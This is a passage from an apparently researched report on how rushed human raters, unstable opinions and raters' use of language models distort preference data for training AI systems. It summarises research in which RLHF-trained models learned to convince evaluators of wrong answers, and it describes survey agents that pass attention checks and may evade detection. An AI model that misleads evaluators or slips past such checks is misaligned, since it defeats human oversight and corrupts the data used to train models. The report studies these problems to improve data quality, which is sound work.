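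The participants judged general outputs, and the experiment did not compare short time limits with long ones. It is therefore only an inference that hurry strengthens the effect, but a plausible one, because checking a claim takes longer than noticing its tone. This matters a good deal for advice, because the Berlin criteria give credit for recognising what nobody can know, and a confident tone tends to hide that uncertainty. A rater who relies on confidence may mark down an answer for admitting uncertainty, which a trained rater would reward.

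Time pressure also affects what opinion, if any, a rater has. Decades of research into surveys and decisions found that people often answer questions on which they hold no view, or build a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the human feedback used to train language models. They challenge the assumption, seemingly built into asking for a rating, that the rater already has an opinion and only needs to state it.

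Suppose a rater with plenty of time would think of ten considerations, six favouring reply A and four favouring reply B, and would choose A. If every consideration is equally likely to come to mind, a rater who stops after one chooses A 60 per cent of the time, rising to 67 per cent after three and 74 per cent after five. A rater who judged the same pair on two days, using one consideration each time, would make the same choice only 52 per cent of the time.

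Some considerations come to mind much more easily than others. If reply B opens with a striking promise, most people will think of that first, and a short time limit will shift their ratings in the same direction.

### Why hurried raters may agree more

High inter-rater agreement is not a safe sign that a time limit is generous enough, though requesters may read it that way. In an invented example, careful raters choose the wiser of two replies 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Hurried raters choose the longer reply 90 per cent of the time and ignore everything else. The wiser reply and the longer reply each appear equally often on the left and on the right. Two careful raters would agree on 62.5 per cent of pairs on average, while two hurried raters would agree on at least 80 per cent.

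Researchers often correct agreement for luck with Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the share of items on which two raters agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, which is one half here. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| | Careful raters | Hurried raters, length unrelated to wisdom | Hurried raters, longer reply wiser in 70% of pairs |
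|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 63% | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One rater picks the wiser reply | 75% | 50% | 66% |
| Majority of eleven picks the wiser reply | 97% | 50% | 70% |

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for two raters who both choose the longer reply, because they really do agree, though about length rather than wisdom. On a commonly used scale, a kappa of 0.64 is "substantial" and 0.25 is only "fair". James warns that not all researchers accept these thresholds, and concludes that agreement indicates reliability in a given context and is not an absolute measure of quality.

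Pooling ratings widens the gap between careful and hurried raters. Eleven careful raters correct one another's mistakes and choose the wiser reply in 97 per cent of pairs. Eleven hurried raters make the same mistake, so a majority of them cannot do better than length itself, even if length is a fairly good guide to wisdom, as in the last column. A requester who tested single raters would see a gap of nine percentage points between careful and hurried work, but the gap in the pooled data is 27.

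Agreement rises only if hurried raters rely on the same cue. If one picks the longer reply and another the warmer one, and the two features are unrelated, they agree half the time and kappa falls to zero, which the requester would notice. Good agreement under a tight time limit is therefore suspect mainly when one reply obviously stands out, as an edited 317-word answer does beside a 113-word comment.

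Strain could also bias many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may change what raters reward. In their reward-model formula, each reply's value r also depends on the rater's state, and the reward model learns from the average over all the states in which people worked. If rested raters value reply A one point above reply B, they choose A 73 per cent of the time, and if strained raters value A one point below B, they choose it 27 per cent of the time. When strained raters supply 80 per cent of the labels, A wins only 36 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model scores B about 0.57 points higher. More labels from the same workplace would make that estimate more precise without moving it towards the rested raters' view.

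Shared conditions can also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. By a standard formula, n raters whose errors correlate at ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred raters provide about as much information as five independent ones.

So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no data on raters, and they write more about prolonged distress than about deadlines. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who rank replies. Published preference datasets usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload, so outside researchers can't tell hurried labels from careful ones.

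### The same rater on another occasion

Repeated items can reveal some of the inconsistency that agreement between raters hides. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of identical or similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people scored replies from language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20 per cent of the PRISM pairs and 36 per cent of the PluriHarms pairs.

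Some of the differences were extreme. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded in different technical language. In a milder case, closer to rating advice, someone scored a language model's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Advice that takes no side in a marriage can be read in the same two ways.

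The researchers classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave exactly the same content scores that differed by 15 points or more. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 an opinion constructed on the spot. In most of the rest, the rater seemed to have misread or misunderstood the task. These proportions do not describe ratings in general, because the researchers chose only cases with large differences.

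Inconsistent raters affected the pooled results in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A requester with only a few raters per item could therefore change a similar share of labels by deciding whom to exclude.

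The figure shows how unstable such judgments are, but not how much of the instability comes from time pressure. Ghafouri and colleagues neither varied nor measured time pressure, and mention it only in passing as something that encourages snap judgments. General carelessness is another obvious explanation. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained little of the variation.

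A flipped label is not necessarily a corrected one. People who score nearly every prompt close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the scale's upper limit could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. When the ratings are of wisdom, a consistency check would also pass a rater who always rewards length, or one who steadily reads "helpful" as "informative" when the requester meant "kind". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such checks cannot detect these differences in interpretation.

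An experiment could separate the effect of time limits from these other influences by randomly assigning raters three or fifteen minutes, giving both groups the same dilemmas, and repeating a few of them a week later. If hurried raters form opinions from fewer considerations, those given three minutes should contradict themselves more often. If hurried raters all rely on the same cue, they should contradict themselves less often and prefer the longer or more confident reply more often. Either result would give a requester information that an agreement score alone can't.

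### Limits at work

Contractors who rate for AI developers often work under time limits. The communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria said that when her client cut the time per task and stopped paying for overruns, the project's workforce also tripled and new tasks disappeared within seconds. She went from 20 billed hours a week to three in her final two weeks, and was not paid for the hours she spent refreshing the page. Instructions kept changing, team leaders rarely answered questions, and colleagues worried that one poorly rated task could end their contract.

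Victoria's experience complicates the model of pay and care. When tasks are scarce, a rater ought to take longer over each one. But a rater who overruns the time limit earns nothing for the task, so taking longer puts her pay at risk. Victoria is one anonymous worker, and Bianet does not say that she judged advice.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. The largest numbers worked for suppliers such as Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, and some rated Google's products. Many receive an "average estimated time" for each task, and over half of those who do said it is often too short to complete the task accurately. Among all respondents, 87 per cent said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate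 training.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited for the survey through social media and workers' networks, which probably reached people with grievances more easily than contented ones, and both organisations campaign for better conditions. Respondents did many kinds of work, from moderating content to writing prompts. Still, the complaint about time is specific, and that figure excludes people who work without a stated time.

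The Guardian's 2025 reporting on AI raters, including Google's, supports this. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* says that many of the people The Guardian interviewed had too little time to produce a considered result. The SlashGear writer, who has also rated AI replies for money, had the same experience. One rater complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". Each of these problems makes the others worse. For example, a rater with three minutes and a vague standard has to spend part of that time working out what the question means, while a clear standard would leave more of it for the judgment itself.

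Google has at times openly asked raters for quick judgments. Guidelines for raters of Bard, its chatbot in 2023, told them to grade answers from current knowledge or a quick web search, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The guidelines added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge how helpful and truthful the chatbot was about doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. This example is close to advice, and a rater with no medical training and no time to check could judge little except whether the answer sounded right.

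Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, describes contractors of this sort at GlobalLogic, called "super raters". Most have master's degrees or doctorates, and one had spent nearly a decade working in elementary schools. On paper, they resemble the experienced judges a requester of wisdom ratings would want. Fraizer also reports that the company expected content moderators to maintain 97 per cent accuracy but forbade them to ask each other too many questions. Berlin raters' training, by contrast, depends on such discussion. An experienced teacher with only a few minutes and no chance to talk to other raters may score advice much as anyone else would.

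### Wrong answers that look right

None of these accounts measures how many errors a time limit causes, which requires tasks with known answers. Wen and colleagues used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a language model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct computer program. They compared the model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

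Training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 per cent for the reading questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have believed the model had improved.

Every evaluator worked under a time limit, so the rise came from the change in the model. It remains unknown how many of the errors an unhurried person would have caught. The experiment does give a reason to distrust cues that used to work. In the last column of the table above, the longer reply is wiser in 70 per cent of pairs, so a rater who picks it is usually right. Once a developer trains a model to produce whatever such raters choose, the model can write longer replies that are no wiser, and the raters' accuracy drifts towards 50 per cent even though they are as careful as before.

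This failure was visible because the correct answers were known. A model that has learned to sound wise would fool hurried raters in the same way, but there would be no answer key to reveal it. In the two 2026 papers, Ghafouri and colleagues show how easily a rater's judgment changes, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way that working conditions could change many judgments together. Neither paper compared different time limits, so their effect is still largely inferred.

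### Quick answers that survive reflection

There are good reasons not to assume that a slow judgment will differ from a quick one. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected quick and slower judgments of the same questions, some asking for rough numerical estimates and others asking whether a political statement was true. Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers wanted to know whether an algorithm could predict them from many quick ones and a few slow ones.

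Their plan depends on quick judgments helping to predict slow ones. If they do, anyone collecting wisdom ratings could usefully replace some careful ratings with a large number of quick ones. But both of their tasks involve facts, so people can use an extra minute to calculate or search, while a rater considering a marital dilemma has nothing comparable to look up.

Judgments about moral dilemmas are closer to judgments of wisdom. In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to respond twice to each of several dilemmas that set harm to one person against a benefit to several others. People gave their first answer under time pressure, while a second mental task took up part of their attention. They could then reflect for as long as they liked before answering again. Psychologists had long supposed that people need to deliberate before they can put the greater good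 first.

Across four studies, in more than 70 per cent of cases where people chose the greater good after reflection, they had already chosen it before reflecting. If the same holds for advice, a requester who triples the time allowed would pay three times as much per item and get the same choice in most cases, perhaps with better arguments for it.

The result is less reassuring for wisdom ratings for three reasons. First, these dilemmas are short and offer two clear options, so time pressure restricts thinking much more than reading. With hundreds of words of advice, a hurried person can miss more. Second, people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it, in which case the second response would understate how much a fresh, slow judgment would differ from the first. Third, an answer can be stable without being sound. When the two answers match, the first impression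 may have been right, or people may have used the extra time to defend it, and the dilemmas have no agreed solution that would show which.

More time can reverse the result of a comparison even if only a minority of raters change their choice. Suppose that 20 per cent of raters do. If equal numbers switch in each direction, the pooled result stays the same. If they all switch from the polished reply to the plain one, a preference of 57 to 43 for the polished reply becomes 63 to 37 for the plain one. A requester therefore learns more from the direction of the changes than from the share of raters who change their minds.

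### When extra minutes should help

Extra time most clearly helps raters who would otherwise not finish reading, since they cannot weigh a qualification they have not seen. In the example of a dilemma with two replies, reading takes just under four minutes, and longer for slower readers or people working in a second language. A limit based on the average time of earlier workers may be too short, particularly if some of them skimmed.

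Above that point, the benefit of more time depends on how the replies differ. If one reply overlooks a fact in the dilemma, contradicts itself or recommends something that will probably backfire, more time gives the rater a chance to notice, much as it helped proofreaders in Ho and colleagues' study find spelling mistakes. More time should help most when both replies are fluent and confident, as language models' replies now normally are, because a hurried rater can't use fluency or confidence to tell them apart.

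The study of building entrances by Laux and colleagues suggests that raters also need to know what they are looking for. A rater who has studied the Berlin criteria can use two extra minutes to check whether the reply considers Joyce's age and what she cannot know about her son's future. A rater asked only "How useful is this?" may spend that time rereading the passage that made the first impression.

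Extra time is likely to add little when two complete, sensible replies differ over values. If one puts loyalty first and the other honesty, a rater with a settled view will see at once which one they agree with, and the results of Bago and De Neys suggest that reflection usually won't change that choice. The extra minutes may still produce reasons that the requester wants to read. But a longer limit doesn't ensure that raters think for longer, and those paid per task can spend the time on something else, so some designs require written reasons or discussion.

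## How many raters use language models

A rater who wants to finish sooner can give the dilemma and the replies to a language model. Some raters consult the model, perhaps asking which reply is better, and then decide for themselves. Others submit its answer as their own. Raters with more technical skill can automate the whole task with an agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser.

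A rater who consults a language model may leave evidence only in their chat history. Pasting leaves a record in the browser, and the pasted text often reads like a model's. An agent may operate the page in ways that people don't, such as entering text without keystrokes. Researchers have used all of these signs to count users, and their estimates range from 1 per cent or less to more than 80 per cent.

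### Summaries on Mechanical Turk in 2023

An early estimate comes from a writing task in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the researchers offered Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical research paper into about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a language model.

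Two of the researchers had used the same 16 abstracts in a 2019 experiment, so they already had 128 summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They generated another 320 with ChatGPT, using the workers' instructions as the prompt, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to tell the two apart. In tests it was right 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent when the abstracts were not in its training data. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, had identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

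The classifier gives each text a probability of being synthetic, and the researchers had to choose a threshold for counting a text as synthetic. With a threshold of 50 per cent, they attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) to ChatGPT. With a threshold of 98 per cent, they attributed 15 (33 per cent). The range of 33 to 46 per cent therefore reflects only the choice of threshold. The sample of 46 summaries by 44 workers adds a good deal more uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 20 to 45 per cent for the strict threshold and 31 to 61 per cent for the loose one.

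Software on the page also recorded keystrokes and pasting. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate, because one that wrongly flagged one human summary in ten would still get all five right 59 per cent of the time. Pasting alone is also weak evidence of language-model use, since many workers copied passages from the abstract and rearranged them. The stronger evidence comes from 13 pasted summaries that shared almost no continuous text with the abstract. The classifier attributed ten of them to ChatGPT at the strict threshold.

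Many of these workers almost certainly used ChatGPT for this job. But the study covered only 44 workers, all on one platform, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far the result extends to other tasks. Their later experiment on preventing the practice also used a summarization task.

### Why a score differs from a summary

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that writing a summary would take about four minutes. If ChatGPT cut this to half a minute, it would be an obvious shortcut, since a worker would have few quicker ways to produce 100 acceptable words about a diet trial.

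A rater might need half a minute to paste the dilemma and the replies into a chatbot, but only a second to click on a reply at random. Someone who only wants the fee and expects no checks has no reason to use a model. A panel could therefore contain many careless raters and few model-assisted ratings.

Checks can give raters more reason to use a model. If the form won't accept an answer for the first 20 seconds, a rater loses little time by asking a model. If the requester drops people whose scores are far from everyone else's, a model's answer is probably safer than a random click. And if the requester asks for written reasons, the evidence from summaries is more relevant, because rating becomes partly a writing task.

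The method of counting doesn't carry over to numerical ratings either. A classifier needs prose to work on, and it can't tell whether a rater chose a 5 or ChatGPT recommended it. The rater can also type the number, which leaves no pasting to detect.

### Surveys and chat histories

Surveys are a closer comparison, since they mix written answers with clicks. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected participants of using a language model if they had copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, had pasted as many times as there were open questions, or had admitted using a model. On the basic five-minute survey, these criteria flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

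Four of the 50 Prolific participants met the criteria, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 19 per cent. One person in 50 met them on a longer version of the survey, and nobody did on a version that asked participants not to use AI. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is too wide to be due to chance. However, about 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may not have been separate people.

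According to Xu and Malkin, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text. Xu and Malkin treat this as an upper limit on language-model use, because people copy and paste for other reasons too.

Xu and Malkin don't know whether anyone used a model for the multiple-choice questions, but one result suggests that many suspected model users did not. Three leading chatbots correctly answered a reading-comprehension question from the survey, yet only 67 per cent of suspected users got it right, compared with 91 per cent of the others. The researchers suspect that some people had a model write their text answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention. Nearly all the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the pattern may be partly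 specific to that platform. If wisdom raters do the same, they could paste in a fluent explanation for a score that neither they nor the model had thought about.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week, and matched the two by time. They used a language model to classify the conversations that took place during a study by whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. One of the researchers checked 100 submissions by hand and reached the same classification as the model on 88.

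Between December 2022 and February 2026, 408 people made 712,930 submissions and used ChatGPT on 7,100 of them (1 per cent). The rate did not detectably rise over that period. Yet 68 per cent of these people had used ChatGPT on at least one study. Both figures can be true because each person made about 1,750 submissions on average. If everyone had used ChatGPT on a random 1 per cent of their submissions, practically all of them would have used it at least once.

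The 21 people with the most ChatGPT-assisted submissions, 5 per cent of the sample, accounted for 64 per cent of all such submissions. The published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT on only about one submission in 18.

These people may not be typical, since all of them used ChatGPT regularly. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers whom they had not selected for using AI. Of those asked directly, 11 per cent said they had used AI to help complete a study. Others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them, so that nobody had to admit to any one statement. This method gave an estimate of 14 per cent, which was not significantly different from the 11 per cent who said so directly.

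Both answers are probably too low. In a follow-up survey, about 63 per cent of Prolific workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 per cent of those had used it on a study, as in the sample with chat histories, then at least 43 per cent of all workers would have done so. The gap may arise partly because the people who donated their histories were experienced workers with more opportunities to use it, and partly because some of those surveyed forgot or preferred not to say.

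The 1 per cent figure also has gaps. Three quarters of the donors used another chatbot or AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not have their histories from those services. If the other services helped with as many submissions as ChatGPT did, and with different ones, the rate would be 2 per cent. The researchers also could not see what people finally submitted, so the count includes people who read ChatGPT's answer and then reconsidered, as well as people who copied it.

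The difference in the studies covered partly explains the gap between Xu and Malkin's 8 per cent and the 1 per cent from the chat histories. Xu and Malkin's survey contained several open questions, while the chat histories covered more than 127,000 studies of every kind, including many that gave participants little reason to use a language model. Lin's review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use at close to one third in text-heavy crowd work.

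Cheating is most profitable when requesters accept nearly all of it. The chat-history data show that researchers on Prolific approved 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions, almost the same share as unassisted ones. The approved assisted submissions included all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI. Assistance was also more common on better-paid studies, even after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for length. Higher pay may make a shortcut more attractive, or better-paid studies may ask for harder work.

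### Contractors on OpenAI's projects

Contractors hired through AI-training firms are closer to the people who now judge advice for developers. The technology site 404 Media has reported that some who work on OpenAI's models read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies, including for sycophancy. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had been fired for having AI do the work.

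Cox relied on internal documents and on interviews with three unnamed contractors. Two said that firms had dismissed people for using AI. One said that colleagues use it "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." One admitted having used AI, saying they "just needed a little boost," and showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

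Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. This supports the contractors' claim that dismissals happen, but the statement does not include the number of dismissals.

One of the documents tells reviewers, who check other contractors' work, not to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because "they are not reliable", and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers should look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, but judge the overall pattern. They should not tell contractors what made them suspicious.

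Apart from speed, those signs appear only in written text. A contractor who asks a model which reply is better, waits a few minutes and then writes the critique unaided would show none of them. Reviewers may therefore catch mainly people who paste a model's text and miss those who take only its verdict. They may also sometimes accuse people whose own writing is repetitive.

The report shows that some paid specialists use language models, but it gives no rate. According to one document, projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. If "tons" meant 100 out of 10,000, firms would have caught 1 per cent, and if it meant 1,000, they would have caught 10 per cent. Even a precise count would include only the people reviewers had noticed.

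International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* adds that some assignments reviewing ChatGPT conversations reportedly paid more than $50 an hour. If the dismissed contractors earned similar sums, good pay did not stop them from using AI. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox about ignoring the results and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst reply, which took even less effort than using a language model.

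### The dispute over automated respondents

One person could in principle run many agents, so a few people could supply a large share of a panel's answers. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* in the journal PNAS. He had built an agent that passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks, the simple questions that survey designers include to catch people who aren't reading. A requester can no longer treat a passed attention check as proof that a person answered. Westwood's experiment didn't measure how many agents were already answering surveys.

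Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he conflates three distinct risks: a person getting help with an answer, an agent completing a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent taking part in a managed panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood's agent completed surveys from a link, but his warning depends on agents being able to join a panel and remain on it undetected. Such an agent would need a verified account and a believable work history, and would have to avoid patterns that the platform could spot across many surveys.

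The distinction is sound, and it matters for anyone collecting wisdom ratings. An open link posted on a forum lacks the protection of a panel's account checks. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot test his central claims. However, their two-page reply contains no new data, and PNAS rejected it. The five authors disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

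Some of the same researchers then tested for AI agents among survey respondents. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms, including panels that recruit their own members, marketplaces that pass on respondents from many suppliers, and hybrids of the two. Their main test was an automated check of the environment in which the survey was running, and their second test used six behavioural indicators. The automated check flagged between 11 and 16 per cent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1 per cent on any other platform.

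Even the Mechanical Turk cases may not have come from language models. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots the researchers ran on the same survey beat people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues think they mostly found old-fashioned bots, scripts that fill in forms without understanding them. They also found that the quality of human answers varied widely between types of platform and was highest on panels that recruit their own members. This variation mattered several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers.

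Prolific is such a panel, so the result is good for its business. It also funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the study's authors, including Gordon, are Prolific employees and a third is a former adviser, while the remaining academics said the firm had not paid them. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the claims because Prolific has not made its tool available to outside researchers. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online surveys and took no part in the research, called the work rigorous.

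In a trial before the main study, the tool caught all 125 surveys that five agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. That is a good result, but a tool that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people would still have a 29 per cent chance of making no mistakes with 124 of them, so the few cases on the better platforms could all be human. The trial also provides little evidence about agents unlike the five it included. The study would count any agent that evaded the check as a person, and probably as a careful one.

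Xu and Malkin believe that none of their participants used a browser agent in the summer of 2025, when such products were not yet widely available. In February 2026 they tested three commercial agents on their own survey, and the agents completed it in 63 of 270 attempts. Google's Gemini refused every time. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another preprint, found high variance in AI-agent responding across seven platforms, so a low figure for one panel is weak evidence about others.

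Each of these counts covers one period, and the technology is changing fast. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### How much of this applies to ratings

The main estimates differ in what they count as well as in where they were made.

| Behaviour and source | Panel | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries, 2023 (Veselovsky and colleagues) | Mechanical Turk | 33–46% of summaries |
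| Suspected help with written survey answers, 2025 (Xu and Malkin) | Mechanical Turk | 83.7% of participants |
| Suspected help with written survey answers, 2025 (Xu and Malkin) | Prolific | 8% of participants |
| Observed help from ChatGPT, 2022–2026 (Sehgal and colleagues) | Prolific, weekly ChatGPT users | 1% of submissions |
| Automated respondents, 2026 (Gordon and colleagues) | Mechanical Turk | 11–16% of respondents |
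| Automated respondents, 2026 (Gordon and colleagues) | Nine other platforms | 1% or less of respondents |

The three highest figures come from Mechanical Turk, which has closed. Language-model use on Prolific today is probably much lower. None of the rows covers people who judge advice.

The chat histories provide the closest evidence. Among assisted submissions, 53 per cent included help from ChatGPT with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. That is about 3,700 submissions, or half a per cent of all submissions, assisted or not. Among the assisted submissions, 55 per cent included help with something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation.

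That half a per cent is the rate across all kinds of task, not for rating tasks alone. An exact answer may be the result of a sum, and a personal one may be an invented life story. Sehgal and colleagues labelled evaluation and annotation conversations separately but reported them together with attitudes and autobiography. Even with a separate count, working out the rate would require the number of rating tasks. If 10,000 of the submissions were for tasks comparing long replies, the published totals would allow 50 of the 3,700 assisted submissions to be among them, a rate of 0.5 per cent, or 500, a rate of 5 per cent.

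The share of individual ratings that a model influenced could be smaller still. In 40 per cent of assisted submissions, the person sent ChatGPT a single message. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the session. A rater who judges 20 pairs of replies might ask about one difficult dilemma and decide the others alone. Treating all 20 ratings as assisted would overstate how many were affected, and dropping them would discard mostly human work.

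It is also unclear whether people would use language models more or less when rating advice than in other tasks. Comparing two long replies to a stranger's marital crisis takes effort, and a chatbot can do it for them, but they may also want to give their own opinions. Researchers could settle the question by recruiting people who had recently rated advice, collecting their histories from every chatbot they used, matching those histories to work records and counting assistance item by item. Firms such as Mercor could publish how many contractors they checked and how many they removed, which would give at least a minimum rate for that group.

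## What model-assisted ratings do to the results

Raters who copy the same language model all make the same choice, so a fairly small number of them can change which advice wins, whereas raters who click at random mostly cancel one another out. Inter-rater agreement, the usual check on a panel, may stay the same or even improve when raters copy a model.

### When copies change the winner

Suppose 60 per cent of careful raters prefer advice A to advice B, and a share f of the panel submits the verdict of a language model that picks B. Only the careful raters now vote for A, so its share of the votes is

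0.6(1 − f).

A's share of the vote falls below one half once f, the fraction of raters who copy a model's preference for B, exceeds one sixth. On a panel of 100, 17 copied ratings are enough for B to win, although most of the people who thought about the question preferred A.

If a share p of careful raters prefers A, the result flips once f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). A preference of 52 to 48 flips at just under 4 per cent, one of 57 to 43 (the size of the preference for GPT-4 in the Wharton pilot) at about 12 per cent, and one of 75 to 25 at a third. At the 1 per cent rate found in the ChatGPT histories of Prolific workers, only near-ties would flip, but near-ties do occur. Raters in the study by Kumar and colleagues put GPT-4o and GPT-5 level on overall effectiveness.

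Random clicking has a milder effect. Half of the random votes go to A, so its share is 0.6(1 − f) + 0.5f, which never falls below one half. Even if half the panel clicked at random, A would win 55 to 45 on average.

Average scores on a scale also shift. If careful raters give a piece of advice 4 out of 7 and the model gives it 6, the average rises by 0.2 points when a tenth of the panel copies the model. This matters if the model overrates only one of the two sources, because the Wharton team estimated a difference of 0.11 points between GPT-4 and Appiah.

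Raters who copy a model's choices distort the comparison across dilemmas most when those choices consistently favour one source. If the model chooses each source equally often, the overall result moves towards a tie, as it does with random clicking, though the winner on individual dilemmas may still change.

Close election polls are open to the same problem. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*, Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 synthetic respondents could have changed which candidate led in polls from the last week before the 2024 US election.

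### Why agreement may not reveal the copying

Suppose 60 per cent of careful raters prefer advice A to advice B, but 30 per cent of the panel copies a model that picks A. A's share rises from 60 to 72 per cent. Two raters agree if both choose A or both choose B, so the chance of agreement rises from 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 to 0.72² + 0.28² = 0.60. The ratings look more reliable, although nobody's judgment has improved.

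| Share copying the model | Model picks A: votes for A | Model picks A: two raters agree | Model picks B: votes for A | Model picks B: two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 52% | 60% | 52% |
| 10% | 64% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 30% | 72% | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| 50% | 80% | 68% | 30% | 58% |

If the model picks B instead, 30 per cent copying reverses the result but lowers agreement only from 52 to 51 per cent, so a requester monitoring agreement would see nothing unusual.

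In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested how replacing one person with a model changes agreement among raters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. In a group of 19 people who rated films, they replaced each person in turn with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Average α was 0.199 both before and after. In a group of 43 people who judged the truth of political statements, it rose from 0.098 to 0.100.

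The model passed a formal test of equivalence to a human rater on films but failed it on political statements, where it tended to avoid the extreme categories. For the films, it was given only a list and instructions to answer as an average viewer. Its ratings could therefore be mistaken for those of people reporting how much they had enjoyed a film, even though the model had not had that experience.

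Replacing one rater in a large group can't change α much. Even substituting random numbers for one person's ratings lowered it only to 0.164 for films and 0.090 for political statements. If several raters copied one model, they would agree with each other on every item, which could raise α noticeably, but He and colleagues did not test this.

### How many opinions a panel contains

The formula for the effective number of raters, used earlier for shared working conditions, also shows what copying costs. Suppose each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of n ratings then has variance

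σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m independent raters, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

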